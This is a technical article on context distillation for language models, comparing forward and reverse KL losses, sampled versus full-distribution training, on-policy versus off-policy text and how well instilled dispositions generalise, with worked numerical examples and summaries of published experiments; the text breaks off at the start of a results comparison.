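# Loss and Sampling Choices in Context Distillation

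## Context distillation and the three choices it involves

Context distillation trains a large language model to behave without a certain text, called the context, as it does when given that text. The context can be a list of instructions, a description of a character, a set of principles or a few example conversations. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the method under this name in 2021. It removes the need to process the same text at the start of every conversation. A developer can also use it to give a model lasting habits, by describing the habits in plain language and then training the model to keep them without the description. The developer's choices during this process may affect whether the model learns the tendency that the context produced or only the sentences it happened to write while the context was there.

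### Probabilities, system prompts and fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far it computes a score, known as a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new logits for the next position. A response of two hundred tokens is one path among an enormous number that the model might have taken, and at every step the probabilities hold information about the paths it did not take.

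Any text in the model's context shifts these probabilities. Developers rely on this when they write a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, every conversation in the Claude apps starts with a system prompt that supplies current information and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually.

A much shorter system prompt might read, "If you are not sure of an answer, say so." A user asks what year a certain village church was finished, and the model has only vague information about it. In this simplified example, only three opening tokens matter: "I" (as in "I'm not certain"), "Probably" and "1874". With the system prompt, their logits might be 3.0, 2.3 and 1.2, which softmax turns into roughly 60%, 30% and 10%. Without it, the same model might put 20% on "I", 10% on "Probably" and 70% on "1874". The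 numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the system prompt can make the model more likely to express doubt without changing its information about the church.

A system prompt affects a model only while it is in the context, but fine-tuning has a lasting effect because it changes the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its logits. Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model, which has already learned from a huge body of text, on a smaller set of examples.

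Context distillation uses fine-tuning to make the effect of a context last. The developer runs the model in two roles, as a prompted teacher and as a student. The teacher receives the context, a question and the response up to some point, and the student receives the same input without the context. Training then moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. In ordinary distillation, the teacher is usually a larger or better model. In context distillation, the two usually start out identical, as in the definition in *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), and the teacher's only advantage is the context.

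### The first version

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted a simple baseline for making a language model helpful, honest and harmless. Their context was 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two members of the team wrote it quickly and did not try to optimise it. It worked fairly well, but it took up much of the 8,192 tokens their models could process at once and required extra computation every time it was used.

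Fine-tuning the model on the conversations themselves, the obvious remedy, has two problems. First, 14 conversations make a tiny dataset, and a model can overfit to it and lose other abilities. Second, and more fundamentally, fine-tuning on a text teaches the model to expect texts like it, whereas having the text in its context makes the model predict what comes next. In Askell and colleagues' counting example, a model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its context gives a very high probability to 64. A model fine-tuned on the same list learns to count with great confidence, but it doesn't learn to begin at 64. In the uncertainty example, a model fine-tuned on the line "If you are not sure of an answer, say so" likewise becomes more likely to write that line, which is different from obeying it.

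Their alternative was to fine-tune with the loss

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the context, $p_0$ the original model, $p_\theta$ the student and $X$ text from a large corpus. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. At a single position it is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

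with the sum running over all tokens $a$. The order of the two matters. With the teacher as $P$ this is the forward KL, an average over the teacher's probabilities, and it penalises the student for missing what the teacher might say. With the student as $P$ it is the reverse KL, which penalises the student for saying what the teacher would not. In the church example the forward KL is about 0.79 and comes mostly from the student's neglect of "I" and "Probably". The reverse KL is about 1.03, and it comes entirely from the 70% that the student puts on "1874". The loss of Askell and colleagues is the forward KL.

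They placed the context, and a label opening a new conversation, ahead of samples of existing text. Half of this text was generic pretraining data, and half was questions and answers from Stack Exchange, with the answers labelled as the assistant's. They ran their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, over the text once and stored only the 50 highest log-probabilities at each position, because storing all 65,536 would have taken far more space. They combined the probability of all the remaining tokens into one extra category, so the loss compared 51 numbers at each position. The student could learn the total probability the teacher assigned to these remaining tokens, but not how the teacher divided it among them.

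In this set-up, the loss compared the teacher's and student's probabilities on text written by people, rather than on text from either model. Students of every size, down to 13 million parameters, were trained with the same 52-billion-parameter teacher, so for all but the largest student the procedure was partly ordinary distillation from a better model.

The team then compared models with the context in the prompt, distilled models and unmodified models. Distillation did about as well as the context itself on about 200 pairs of responses that the team had written to test helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other qualities. It slightly raised the largest models' scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and slightly lowered accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. In large models, it reduced the toxicity of generated text about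 as much as the context did. Crowdworkers who talked to the models preferred the one with the full context to its distilled version about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence of a small loss. Distillation's advantage over plain fine-tuning on the conversations also shrank considerably when the team put two example conversations back in the prompt.

None of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the context improved scores on harmlessness, so the models had picked up a broader disposition than the examples showed. That finding is about the context, though, and a student's similar scores on the same short tests do not establish that it would remain as harmless in situations less like those tests.

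### A general recipe

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) turned the idea into a general procedure with four parts. The first is a source of raw inputs, such as questions. A teacher template adds the context to each input, and a student template adds less context or none. An answer extractor then selects the part of the teacher's response that the student has to learn. In the uncertainty example, the teacher template might add the system prompt and a request to reason first about how reliable the answer is. The student template would pass on only the question, and the extractor would remove the reasoning and keep the final reply.

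Unlike the 2021 version, this one trained the student on responses that the teacher wrote. Snell and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities. They had considered training it only to reproduce the sampled tokens, but rejected this because it throws away the information in the logits and makes the updates noisy. To save memory, they approximated the teacher's distribution at each position with 100 sampled tokens.

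One experiment distilled task descriptions and examples for ten language tasks, using a prompted teacher of 11 billion parameters that was already tuned to follow instructions. Before distillation, the student scored 9.0 on Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, because without the instructions its input did not specify the task. After distillation it scored 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher with the instructions in view. In a second experiment, the student learned to add numbers of up to eight digits without writing out the steps, and its accuracy rose from 0% to 95%. The teacher in that experiment was prompted and had also been fine-tuned on 500 worked additions.

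Another of their experiments gave early evidence that the questions used in training affect what the student learns. They assigned a number to each of four classification tasks. The teacher saw the full instructions, and the student saw only the number. When each task's training inputs came only from that task's own kind of text, the student performed the task correctly 68% of the time when given the right number and 61% of the time when given the wrong one. It had largely learned to recognise the kind of text and ignore the number. When the team mixed the inputs across tasks, the figures were 70% and 16%, so a test using only the right numbers would barely have distinguished the two students.

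### Loss, author and training prompts

Context distillation requires three choices: how the loss compares the student with the teacher, where the responses used for that comparison come from, and which queries (training prompts) those responses answer.

| Choice | Main options | Askell and colleagues | Snell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Sampled-text training; distribution matching by forward KL, reverse KL or a mixture | Forward KL over 51 categories | Distribution matching against 100 sampled tokens |
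| Author of the responses | Prompted teacher; existing text; student | Existing text | Prompted teacher |
| Training prompts | Narrow or broad; close to the context's subject or far from it | Generic text and Stack Exchange questions | Inputs for the task, some of them model-written |

Sampled-text training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the tokens that the teacher sampled. In the church example, the student would be trained on responses that begin with "I" in six cases out of ten and with "1874" in one case out of ten, and it would need many samples to learn the proportions. Distribution matching gives the student all three probabilities at once.

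Training is off-policy when the teacher or another fixed source writes the responses, and on-policy when the current student writes them and the teacher scores them. The difference matters because a model generates each token based on the ones it has already written. If a student starts its response with "1874", it needs training on how the prompted teacher would continue from such an opening (perhaps with "though I may be wrong about that"), and the teacher's own responses may contain few examples.

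These choices are separate. As Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, a loss specifies what the student should predict after a given text, but not where that text came from. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) uses separate settings for the two. One selects the divergence, and its options include forward KL, reverse KL and three intermediate measures. The other sets the share of responses that the student generates to none, half or all. The teacher in that paper was a larger fine-tuned model with no special context, but the same two settings exist when the teacher is a prompted copy of the student.

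The choices interact in one case, on-policy training. A student that only imitated its own samples would learn nothing about the context, so training needs at least the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote.

Named methods tend to obscure these choices because each method combines them. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) combines student-written responses with the reverse KL. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) uses the forward KL, and neither the teacher nor the student generates text. The context is the opening of a document, and the loss is computed over a later sentence of the same document. If one method outperforms another, we can't tell from that result alone whether the difference comes from the loss or from who wrote the text.

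### What would count as a disposition

A student that learns to begin its answers with "I'm not certain, but" has acquired a surface pattern. A disposition is a tendency that also appears in situations the training data did not cover. Five tests help distinguish a disposition from a surface pattern.

1. The behaviour appears in new domains. A student trained on history questions also admits doubt about a drug dose or a line of code.
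2. It appears where the trait has to take a new form. A student that manages files for a user, and is unsure whether a folder holds the only copy, checks before deleting it. No hedging phrase would do here.
3. It withstands contrary instructions. When a user demands a straight answer with no caveats, the student may drop the stock phrase, but it does not present a guess as a fact.
4. The student's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to its logits, resemble those of the teacher with the context in view.
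5. The behaviour stays the same when the developer puts the context back. If the student has absorbed the system prompt, reading it again should change little.

The first four follow a scheme that Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) devised in *Believe It or Not* for false facts implanted in a model. They asked whether such a fact turns up in tasks only indirectly related to it, whether it survives argument and self-criticism, and whether its internal representation resembles that of ordinary knowledge. The fifth comes from *When Context Returns*, in which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled contexts on-policy from prompted teachers. In 8 of their 14 set-ups, the student performed worse when it was given the context again.

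No single test is conclusive. The third is the hardest to interpret because a well-behaved model should follow many contrary instructions, so the sensible comparison is with how far the prompted teacher follows the same instructions.

That comparison applies to every test. A student cannot be expected to learn behavior that the context never produced in the teacher, and contexts often change behavior less than their wording suggests. For example, Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told twelve checkpoints of small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should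 have increased it, so the models were using the phrase without applying the threshold. Larger models may do better, since Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier case study did abstain more as the threshold rose.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false questions. Three commercial models chose it about a third of the time, and they chose an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" almost as often. When the extra option was removed, they correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had avoided. This only partly supports Ling and colleagues' conclusion that the models could have answered, since guessing gives 50%, and a model that knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would get the same score. Some of the doubt was probably real, but real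 doubt does not explain why the models chose "Cerulean" almost as often as "Unknown".

Distilling such a context faithfully would produce a student that abstains often and for poor reasons, and no choice of loss would fix that. The results of Snell and colleagues are consistent with this. Across their ten tasks, the more an added explanation helped the teacher, the more distilling it helped the student (a correlation of 0.75). The teacher's faults also carried over to the student. When they distilled a context stating a changed fact, the teacher wrongly changed its answers about neighbouring facts, scoring 58 on those, compared with 80 for the model without the context. The student scored 48.

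Prompted teachers may be weakest at resisting pressure. Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts for each false fact, as persuasive as possible, and kept the best. With that prompt, Llama 3.3 70B used the fact in code and in estimates several steps removed from it, but often abandoned it when told to answer from first principles or when a second model argued against it. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true produced much firmer beliefs, except where the fact was absurd. Changing the parameters can therefore instill a belief more deeply than a system prompt does. But those documents contained no examples of the fact being abandoned under questioning. A prompted teacher often does abandon it, so a student trained on the teacher's responses to such challenges will learn to abandon it too.

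## What the mathematics of the losses predicts

With unlimited data and enough capacity, a student would learn the teacher's probabilities under any of the usual losses. The losses differ in how quickly and reliably training reaches that result. Some common shortcuts also change the probabilities the student learns, and they can weaken the trait the developer wants to instil.

Suppose the system prompt is again "If you are not sure of an answer, say so", and a user asks for the height of a famous mountain, which the model knows fairly well. Only three opening tokens matter: "The", which leads into a plain statement; "About", which leads into a rounded figure; and "I", as in "I'm not certain". In this invented example, the teacher, which sees the system prompt, gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The student, which doesn't see it, gives them 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. "The" remains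 by far the most likely opening, and the main effect of the context is to make "About" four times as likely.

### Cross-entropy and the two divergences

Let $q_a$ be the teacher's probability for token $a$ and $p_a$ the student's, given the same query and the same prefix (the part of the response written so far). In sampled-text training the teacher draws one token $y$, and the student's loss is the cross-entropy

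$$L_{CE} = -\log p_y$$

Its average over everything the teacher might draw is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[-\log p_y\right] = -\sum_a q_a \log p_a = H(q) + D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here $H(q)$ is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. Nothing the student does can change it, so minimising the average cross-entropy amounts to minimising the forward KL. In the example the two divergences, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), are

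$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = 0.90\ln\tfrac{0.90}{0.97} + 0.08\ln\tfrac{0.08}{0.02} + 0.02\ln\tfrac{0.02}{0.01} \approx 0.057$$

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = 0.97\ln\tfrac{0.97}{0.90} + 0.02\ln\tfrac{0.02}{0.08} + 0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.02} \approx 0.038$$

Training responds to the gradient of the loss, not to its size. It lowers a logit when the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit is positive, and raises it when the derivative is negative. From the softmax formula,

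$$\frac{\partial \log p_b}{\partial z_a} = \mathbf{1}[a=b] - p_a$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. A single sampled token therefore gives the gradient $p_a - \mathbf{1}[a=y]$. Since the teacher draws token $a$ with probability $q_a$, the average of this gradient is

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_a} = p_a - q_a$$

which is exactly the gradient of the forward KL. Sampled text is thus an unbiased but noisy estimate of the full distribution, and Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a technical post by an AI company, accordingly treats the two as having the same objective. For the reverse KL, the student's probabilities appear both inside and outside the logarithm, and the derivative is

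$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_a} = p_a\left[\log\frac{p_a}{q_a} - D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

Both gradients vanish only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Training on sampled text is equivalent to minimising the forward KL only if the text is sampled from the teacher's unaltered distribution. Developers often sample at a reduced temperature, which favours the more likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the teacher in the example would open with "About" only 0.8% of the time. That is less than the student's original 2%, so training on such text would make the student hedge less. Discarding responses that fail a filter also changes the target distribution.

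### How much a sample reveals

The gradient for the logit of "About" averages −0.06, which pushes the logit up slightly. But in the 92% of samples where the teacher opens with something else, the gradient is +0.02, which pushes the logit down. In the other 8%, it is −0.98. The standard deviation is 0.27, 4.5 times the size of the average, so it takes about 80 samples to bring the standard error down to half the size of the average.

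Ten samples have a 43% chance of containing no "About", and it takes 36 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating the teacher's probability for "About" with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 184 samples. The forward KL gives a similar answer, because it is the average evidence per sample that the text came from the teacher and not from the unprompted student. At 0.057 nats per sample, it takes about 52 samples to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the teacher.

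No training set contains the same prefix 52 times, so the noise has to average out across similar positions in different responses. It cancels only to the extent that the network treats those positions alike. A trait that shows in a few tokens per response therefore needs many more training prompts with sampled-text training than with distribution matching.

The noise can also do harm by itself. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, on its own responses. Teacher and student were identical, so the average gradient was zero, yet training at every practical learning rate lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test. Thinking Machines' explanation is that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so training on it changes the model, and the remaining data no longer match the model's distribution. With full probabilities, every term $p_a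 - q_a$ would have been exactly zero, and the model would not have changed.

### Storing only part of the distribution

Full probabilities are bulky. For a trillion tokens of text and the vocabulary of Llama 3, they would fill 128 petabytes, according to Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*. The obvious economy is to keep only the teacher's $k$ most probable tokens. But if $K$ is the set of kept tokens, the gradient of the forward KL becomes

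$$\Big(\sum_{j\in K} q_j\Big)\,p_a - q_a \quad (a \in K), \qquad \Big(\sum_{j\in K} q_j\Big)\,p_a \quad (a \notin K)$$

The optimum is then a scaled-up copy of the teacher's top probabilities, with zero for everything else. The effect on the mountain question is severe. In this table a positive number means that training lowers the token's logit:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Forward KL, top token only | Forward KL, top token and a remainder |
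|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.97 | 0.90 | +0.070 | +0.036 | −0.027 | +0.070 |
| "About" | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.060 | −0.028 | +0.018 | −0.047 |
| "I" | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.010 | −0.007 | +0.009 | −0.023 |

If the loss keeps only the top token, it changes every token's probability in the wrong direction, making the model more certain even though the context had made it more tentative. Keeping two tokens corrects the direction for "The" and "About", but the loss still lowers the probability of "I", which the context had doubled.

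Askell and colleagues avoided the worst of this by adding a category for all the remaining tokens. With such a category, as the last column shows, the kept token gets the correct gradient and the others rise together, but in the student's proportions of two to one instead of the teacher's four to one.

An alternative is to draw tokens at random from the teacher, with repeats, and use their frequencies as the target. Snell and colleagues did something similar with 100 sampled tokens. The gradient $p_a - q_a$ is linear in $q_a$, so if the estimate of the teacher's probabilities is right on average, the gradient is too. This does not work for the reverse KL, which contains $\log q_a$, because a token missing from the sample would have an estimated probability of zero and therefore an infinite penalty.

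Anshumann and colleagues measured the difference while pretraining a student of 300 million parameters. With the teacher's top 12 tokens, the gradient was 58 degrees away from the full-distribution gradient, and even with the top 300 it was 30 degrees away. With random sampling that averaged 12 distinct tokens, it was 4 degrees away. Their teacher was a larger model without any special context, and the student was learning language from scratch, so the harm in context distillation may be larger or smaller. The direction of the bias would be the same, because it follows from the algebra.

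A cap on each token's contribution to the loss can have a similar effect. Such caps are common in on-policy self-distillation, a relative of context distillation in which the teacher is the same model with a worked solution in view. The blogger nrehiew writes in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* that developers introduced the cap because style words such as "wait" showed larger divergences than mathematical terms, and strong updates on them risked ruining the model. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, proved that capping a token's contribution reverses the sign of its gradient. They used a cap of 0.05. "About" contributes 0.111 to the forward KL in the example, so that cap would change its gradient from −0.060 to +0.018. This may be acceptable in mathematics, but when the context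 describes a character, the style words may be what the developer wants to transfer.

### Mode-covering and mode-seeking

A mode is a peak of a distribution, and statisticians call the forward KL mode-covering and the reverse KL mode-seeking. Suppose a teacher opens 49% of its replies with a question, 49% with a warning and 2% with a joke. A crude student can only either put 98% of its probability on the question and 1% on each of the others, or spread its probability evenly over all three. The forward KL is 1.58 for the concentrated student and 0.32 for the even one, so minimising it strongly favours the even student, which opens a third of its replies with a joke. The reverse KL is 0.63 for the concentrated student and 0.68 for the even one, so minimising it slightly favours the concentrated student, which opens only 1% of its replies with a warning.

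*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* uses this contrast to argue against the forward KL, on the grounds that a student without the capacity to reproduce the teacher will spread its probability too widely and hallucinate. The argument is stronger for ordinary distillation into a smaller model than for context distillation, where the student is usually the same network as the teacher and can evidently produce the teacher's probabilities when it has the context. The student still has to store the effect of the context in its parameters, and training may end before it has done so, but there is less reason to expect that it could never match the teacher.

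Tests in ordinary distillation mostly favour the forward KL, partly because of the metric they use. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student of 546 million parameters reached a cross-entropy of 2.42 with the forward KL and 2.70 with the reverse, where lower is better. The paper recommends the forward KL on this basis. But cross-entropy on existing text is itself a forward measure, so it penalises a model heavily for giving low probability to continuations that appear in the text and only lightly for giving some probability to implausible ones.

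### Errors that compound

All of these comparisons hold the prefix fixed. Exposure bias is the mismatch between the prefixes in off-policy training and those the student writes for itself in use. Suppose the student has a 0.1% chance at each token of leaving the range of texts it met in training, and the response is 200 tokens long. If it recovers at once, the expected number of bad tokens is 0.2. If it never recovers, the expected number is about 19, because every token after the first error is also bad. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ and a length of $T$, the expected number grows as $\varepsilon T$ with immediate recovery and roughly as $\varepsilon T^2/2$ with no recovery, as long as $\varepsilon T$ is small.

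The remedy comes from DAgger, an imitation learning method that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2010. The learner acts, an expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those corrections. Agarwal and colleagues brought the idea to language models with generalised knowledge distillation (GKD). MiniLLM, from the same year as GKD, minimises the reverse KL over whole responses. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) describes MiniLLM as also mixing some of the teacher's probability into the student's when drawing each token.

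The reverse KL and student-written text often come as a pair, for a reason that Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, set out. The divergence between whole responses splits exactly into divergences at single positions:

$$D_{KL}\big(q(y)\,\|\,p(y)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\sum_t D_{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

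where $y$ is a whole response and $y_{<t}$ its first $t-1$ tokens. So the forward KL at each position, averaged over teacher-written text, is the forward KL between responses. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ gives the matching result for the reverse KL on student-written text. Even then, the usual on-policy update is not the true gradient of the whole-response divergence. It treats the student's text as fixed and ignores the way a change to one token alters the prefixes that come later.

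A loss over the full vocabulary lets the developer combine either KL divergence with text from either model. If the loss instead uses one sampled token per position, a token from the teacher estimates the forward KL, and a token from the student estimates the reverse KL. As in DAgger, the student can still write the response while the teacher samples its own next token at every position. This estimates the forward KL on the student's text.

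Piskorz and colleagues also derived a prediction from the gradients. Each component of the forward-KL gradient lies between −1 and 1, so a small change in the source of the text can change the update only a little. The reverse-KL gradient contains a log-ratio that can become arbitrarily large when the student assigns high probability to a token that has almost zero probability under the teacher. Piskorz and colleagues tested the prediction on arithmetic puzzles with a larger, fine-tuned teacher and no special context, using text that ranged from strongly teacher-like to strongly student-like. With the forward KL, accuracy stayed above 80% throughout, and at the lower of two learning rates it varied by only 5.2 percentage points. With the reverse KL, accuracy varied widely and was highest on student-like text.

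On-policy training also depends on how the teacher scores tokens that follow a mistake. Thinking Machines show a larger teacher model scoring a student's wrong answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning but a high probability to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it.

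A context's influence on the teacher can weaken in the same way. Piskorz and colleagues instructed a larger teacher to reason in Spanish and distilled it into a student that normally answered in English. Nearly all of the student's responses switched to Spanish with the forward KL or with teacher-written text, but they largely stayed in English with the reverse KL on the student's own text. They think this is probably because a teacher given half a response in English will often continue in English despite the instruction, and a mode-seeking student can satisfy the loss by doing the same. They regard this as a possible advantage, since it keeps incidental habits of the teacher out of the student, but it would be a complete failure for a developer trying to distill the instruction to use Spanish.

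### Tokens that the student never produces

The trouble is greatest when the context calls for something that the student would practically never write. Suppose that the context gives the assistant a new name and a user asks for it. After "My name is", the teacher gives the first token of the name a probability of 0.9, and the student gives it $10^{-6}$. With all other tokens lumped together as one, the derivatives with respect to the name's logit are

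$$\text{forward KL:}\quad 10^{-6} - 0.9 \approx -0.9$$

$$\text{reverse KL:}\quad 10^{-6}\left[\ln\frac{10^{-6}}{0.9} - 2.30\right] \approx -1.6\times10^{-5}$$

The forward-KL gradient is about 56,000 times larger than the reverse-KL gradient. The student is badly wrong here, with a reverse KL of 2.3 nats, but the reverse-KL loss is almost flat, so its gradient provides little correction. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) gives the general result that, as the student's probability for a token goes to zero, the reverse-KL gradient vanishes, while the forward-KL gradient approaches minus the teacher's probability.

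If training adjusted the two logits directly, with a step size of 1, the forward KL would bring the name above 50% in 8 steps, while the reverse KL would need about 33,000. Real training adjusts shared parameters, usually with an optimiser that rescales small gradients, so the gap is probably narrower in practice. Both losses have the same optimum. Cho and colleagues stress in their derivation that the vanishing gradient slows learning under a finite budget but does not make the token unlearnable.

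Estimating the reverse KL from sampled tokens concentrates most of the weak signal in very rare samples. The student samples the name once in a million visits to this position. The gradient on the name's logit is about −13.7 on that visit and about −0.000002 on each of the others. The average is still $-1.6\times10^{-5}$, but a training run of ordinary length will almost certainly never sample the name. Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *EDGE-OPD* when they tried to teach a model a new name. Truncation can remove even the weak signal. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* limits the sum in its reverse KL to the student's own top $k$ tokens, and a token with a probability of $10^{-6}$ is unlikely to be among them.

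Changing the divergence solves only part of the problem if the name is several tokens long. The forward KL on student-written text immediately raises the first token's probability, because the teacher's full distribution includes that token. But the student can't learn to follow it with the second token until it has written the first, so it learns the name one token at a time, in order. Teacher-written text supplies all the correct prefixes in a single update.

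Cho and colleagues separated the two obstacles with prompted teachers. The context was a list of 64 keys with random codes, which the student could not have known. They trained students with the forward and the reverse KL, each on text written by the teacher and on text written by the student. For the easiest codes, both forward-KL students levelled off within 100 steps, while both reverse-KL students were still improving at step 400. The source of the text made little difference under the reverse KL, but it mattered under the forward KL when the codes were long. When the codes went from 23 to 64 tokens with about the same overall probability, the forward-KL student trained on its own text collapsed, while the one trained on the teacher's text still performed well.

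Random codes are an extreme case. A system prompt for candour or warmth mostly raises the probability of tokens to which the student already assigns a few per cent. One such token is "About" in the mountain example, where the reverse-KL gradient is about half the forward one. On-policy reverse KL should therefore transfer a manner of speaking far more easily than a new name, an invented fact or a rule that the model has never followed.

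### Fixed and changing contexts

A student without the context can match a teacher that has it only if the teacher's behaviour depends only on what the student sees. This condition holds when every training example uses the same context. Each combination of query and prefix then has one correct distribution, so a network with enough capacity can bring the loss to zero.

A context that changes from example to example is a different matter. Let $R$ be the changing context and $z$ the query and prefix, which are all the student has. Hossain and colleagues prove that the best student under the forward KL is the average of the teachers,

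$$p^*(a\mid z) = \mathbb{E}_{R\mid z}\big[q(a\mid z,R)\big]$$

and that the loss which remains is the mutual information $I(A;R\mid z)$, the amount that knowledge of the hidden context would help in predicting the teacher's next token $A$. If half the contexts make the teacher answer "yes" with a probability of 0.9, and the other half make it answer "no" with the same confidence, the best student says each half the time. About 0.37 nats of loss remain however long training lasts. For a fixed context the term is zero.

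*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the task is to write a string of identical bits and the student writes bits at random. The teacher is given a hidden bit and repeats it at every position, so it always succeeds. Since the hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the student has written so far, the teacher's average prediction is 50/50 at every position, the same as the student's. *PAST* concludes that distillation doesn't update the student. With ten bits, the student still succeeds about 0.2% of the time.

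On-policy self-distillation with worked solutions is the most common case of a changing context. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined, while the student increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that it could not see. They call the objective ill-posed. They argue that the average gradient is correct, but the gradient from each example also pulls the student towards that example's hidden solution, and these pulls need not cancel during training.

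This account has two weaknesses. First, in a finite dataset with one solution per problem, the problem determines the solution, so a large enough student could memorise the solutions and bring the training loss to zero. The irreducible term therefore limits only students that generalise. Second, the phrase "reference solution" has a simpler explanation. A teacher that sees a reference may mention it on any problem, whatever the reference contains. The average teacher would then mention it too, and a perfect student would copy the habit. Hossain and colleagues found that much of the teacher's influence can be shared across problems in this way. In a model of 1.7 billion parameters, the content of the solution accounted for only 30% of the divergence between teacher and student. The rest came from the thinking-mode template and from the reference block with its instructions.

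The distinction matters for developers who deliberately vary their contexts, for example by rotating between several descriptions of a character. The student learns what the descriptions have in common and averages over the rest, unless the query reveals which description applies. It can then learn to associate the query with the description, as Snell and colleagues' student did when it recognised a task from the kind of text and ignored the task's number. Lazaridis and colleagues cite the irreducible term among the weaknesses of self-distillation, but their identity paragraph was the same for every query. The term was therefore zero in that case, so the student's failure to learn the name must have had another cause.

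### Behaviour beyond the training prompts

Every loss in this family is an average over the training prompts and the prefixes that follow them. Suppose the training prompts are all history questions and the student matches its prompted teacher perfectly on them. Many parameter settings would achieve this with the same loss, whether or not they also make the student admit doubt about a drug dose or check before it deletes a folder. Which setting training reaches depends on the network, its starting point and the optimiser. In context distillation, the student starts as a network that already changes its behaviour in a general way when given the context, and the easiest way to imitate that change may be to make it permanent. This gives some reason to hope that the behaviour will generalise, but it is a conjecture about how networks generalise and does not follow from the loss.

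Students with similar accuracy on the training task can differ on other problems. In Piskorz and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, students trained with the forward KL had similar accuracy on three-number problems regardless of who wrote the training text. On four-number problems, which none of them had trained on, students trained on more student-like text did 10 to 15% better.

A student may not inherit its teacher's behaviour outside the training prompts either. nrehiew trained two teachers to repair faulty code with as few changes as possible, one by supervised fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning. On kinds of fault that were not in the training data, the first teacher scored 0.450 on a measure of unnecessary change and the second scored 0.063. Their on-policy students scored 0.059 and 0.055 respectively. The first student made few unnecessary changes even though its teacher made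 many, probably because both teachers behaved much alike on the faults that the training covered.

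## Comparisons on knowledge and task accuracy

In most experiments on context distillation, the context holds facts or instructions that help a model answer questions, and researchers count how many questions the student gets right without it. These scores make it easy to compare losses and sources of text. They measure dispositions less directly, because a student can gain or lose points for reasons unrelated to the context.

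### Learning documents from probabilities or from samples

The most thorough comparison of losses with prompted teachers is in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2025). The contexts were about 800 documents, made up of product reviews, Wikipedia articles, newspaper articles and Reddit posts. The teacher was the original model with the relevant document in its prompt. The same model wrote 30 training prompts for each test question, without seeing the test, and then answered them. The student learned through an adapter, a set of parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed.

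Llama 3 8B answered 35.6% of the test questions correctly before training, averaged over the four sets, and 93.9% when a search that always found the right document supplied it. Students without the document fell in between, and the loss made a large difference:

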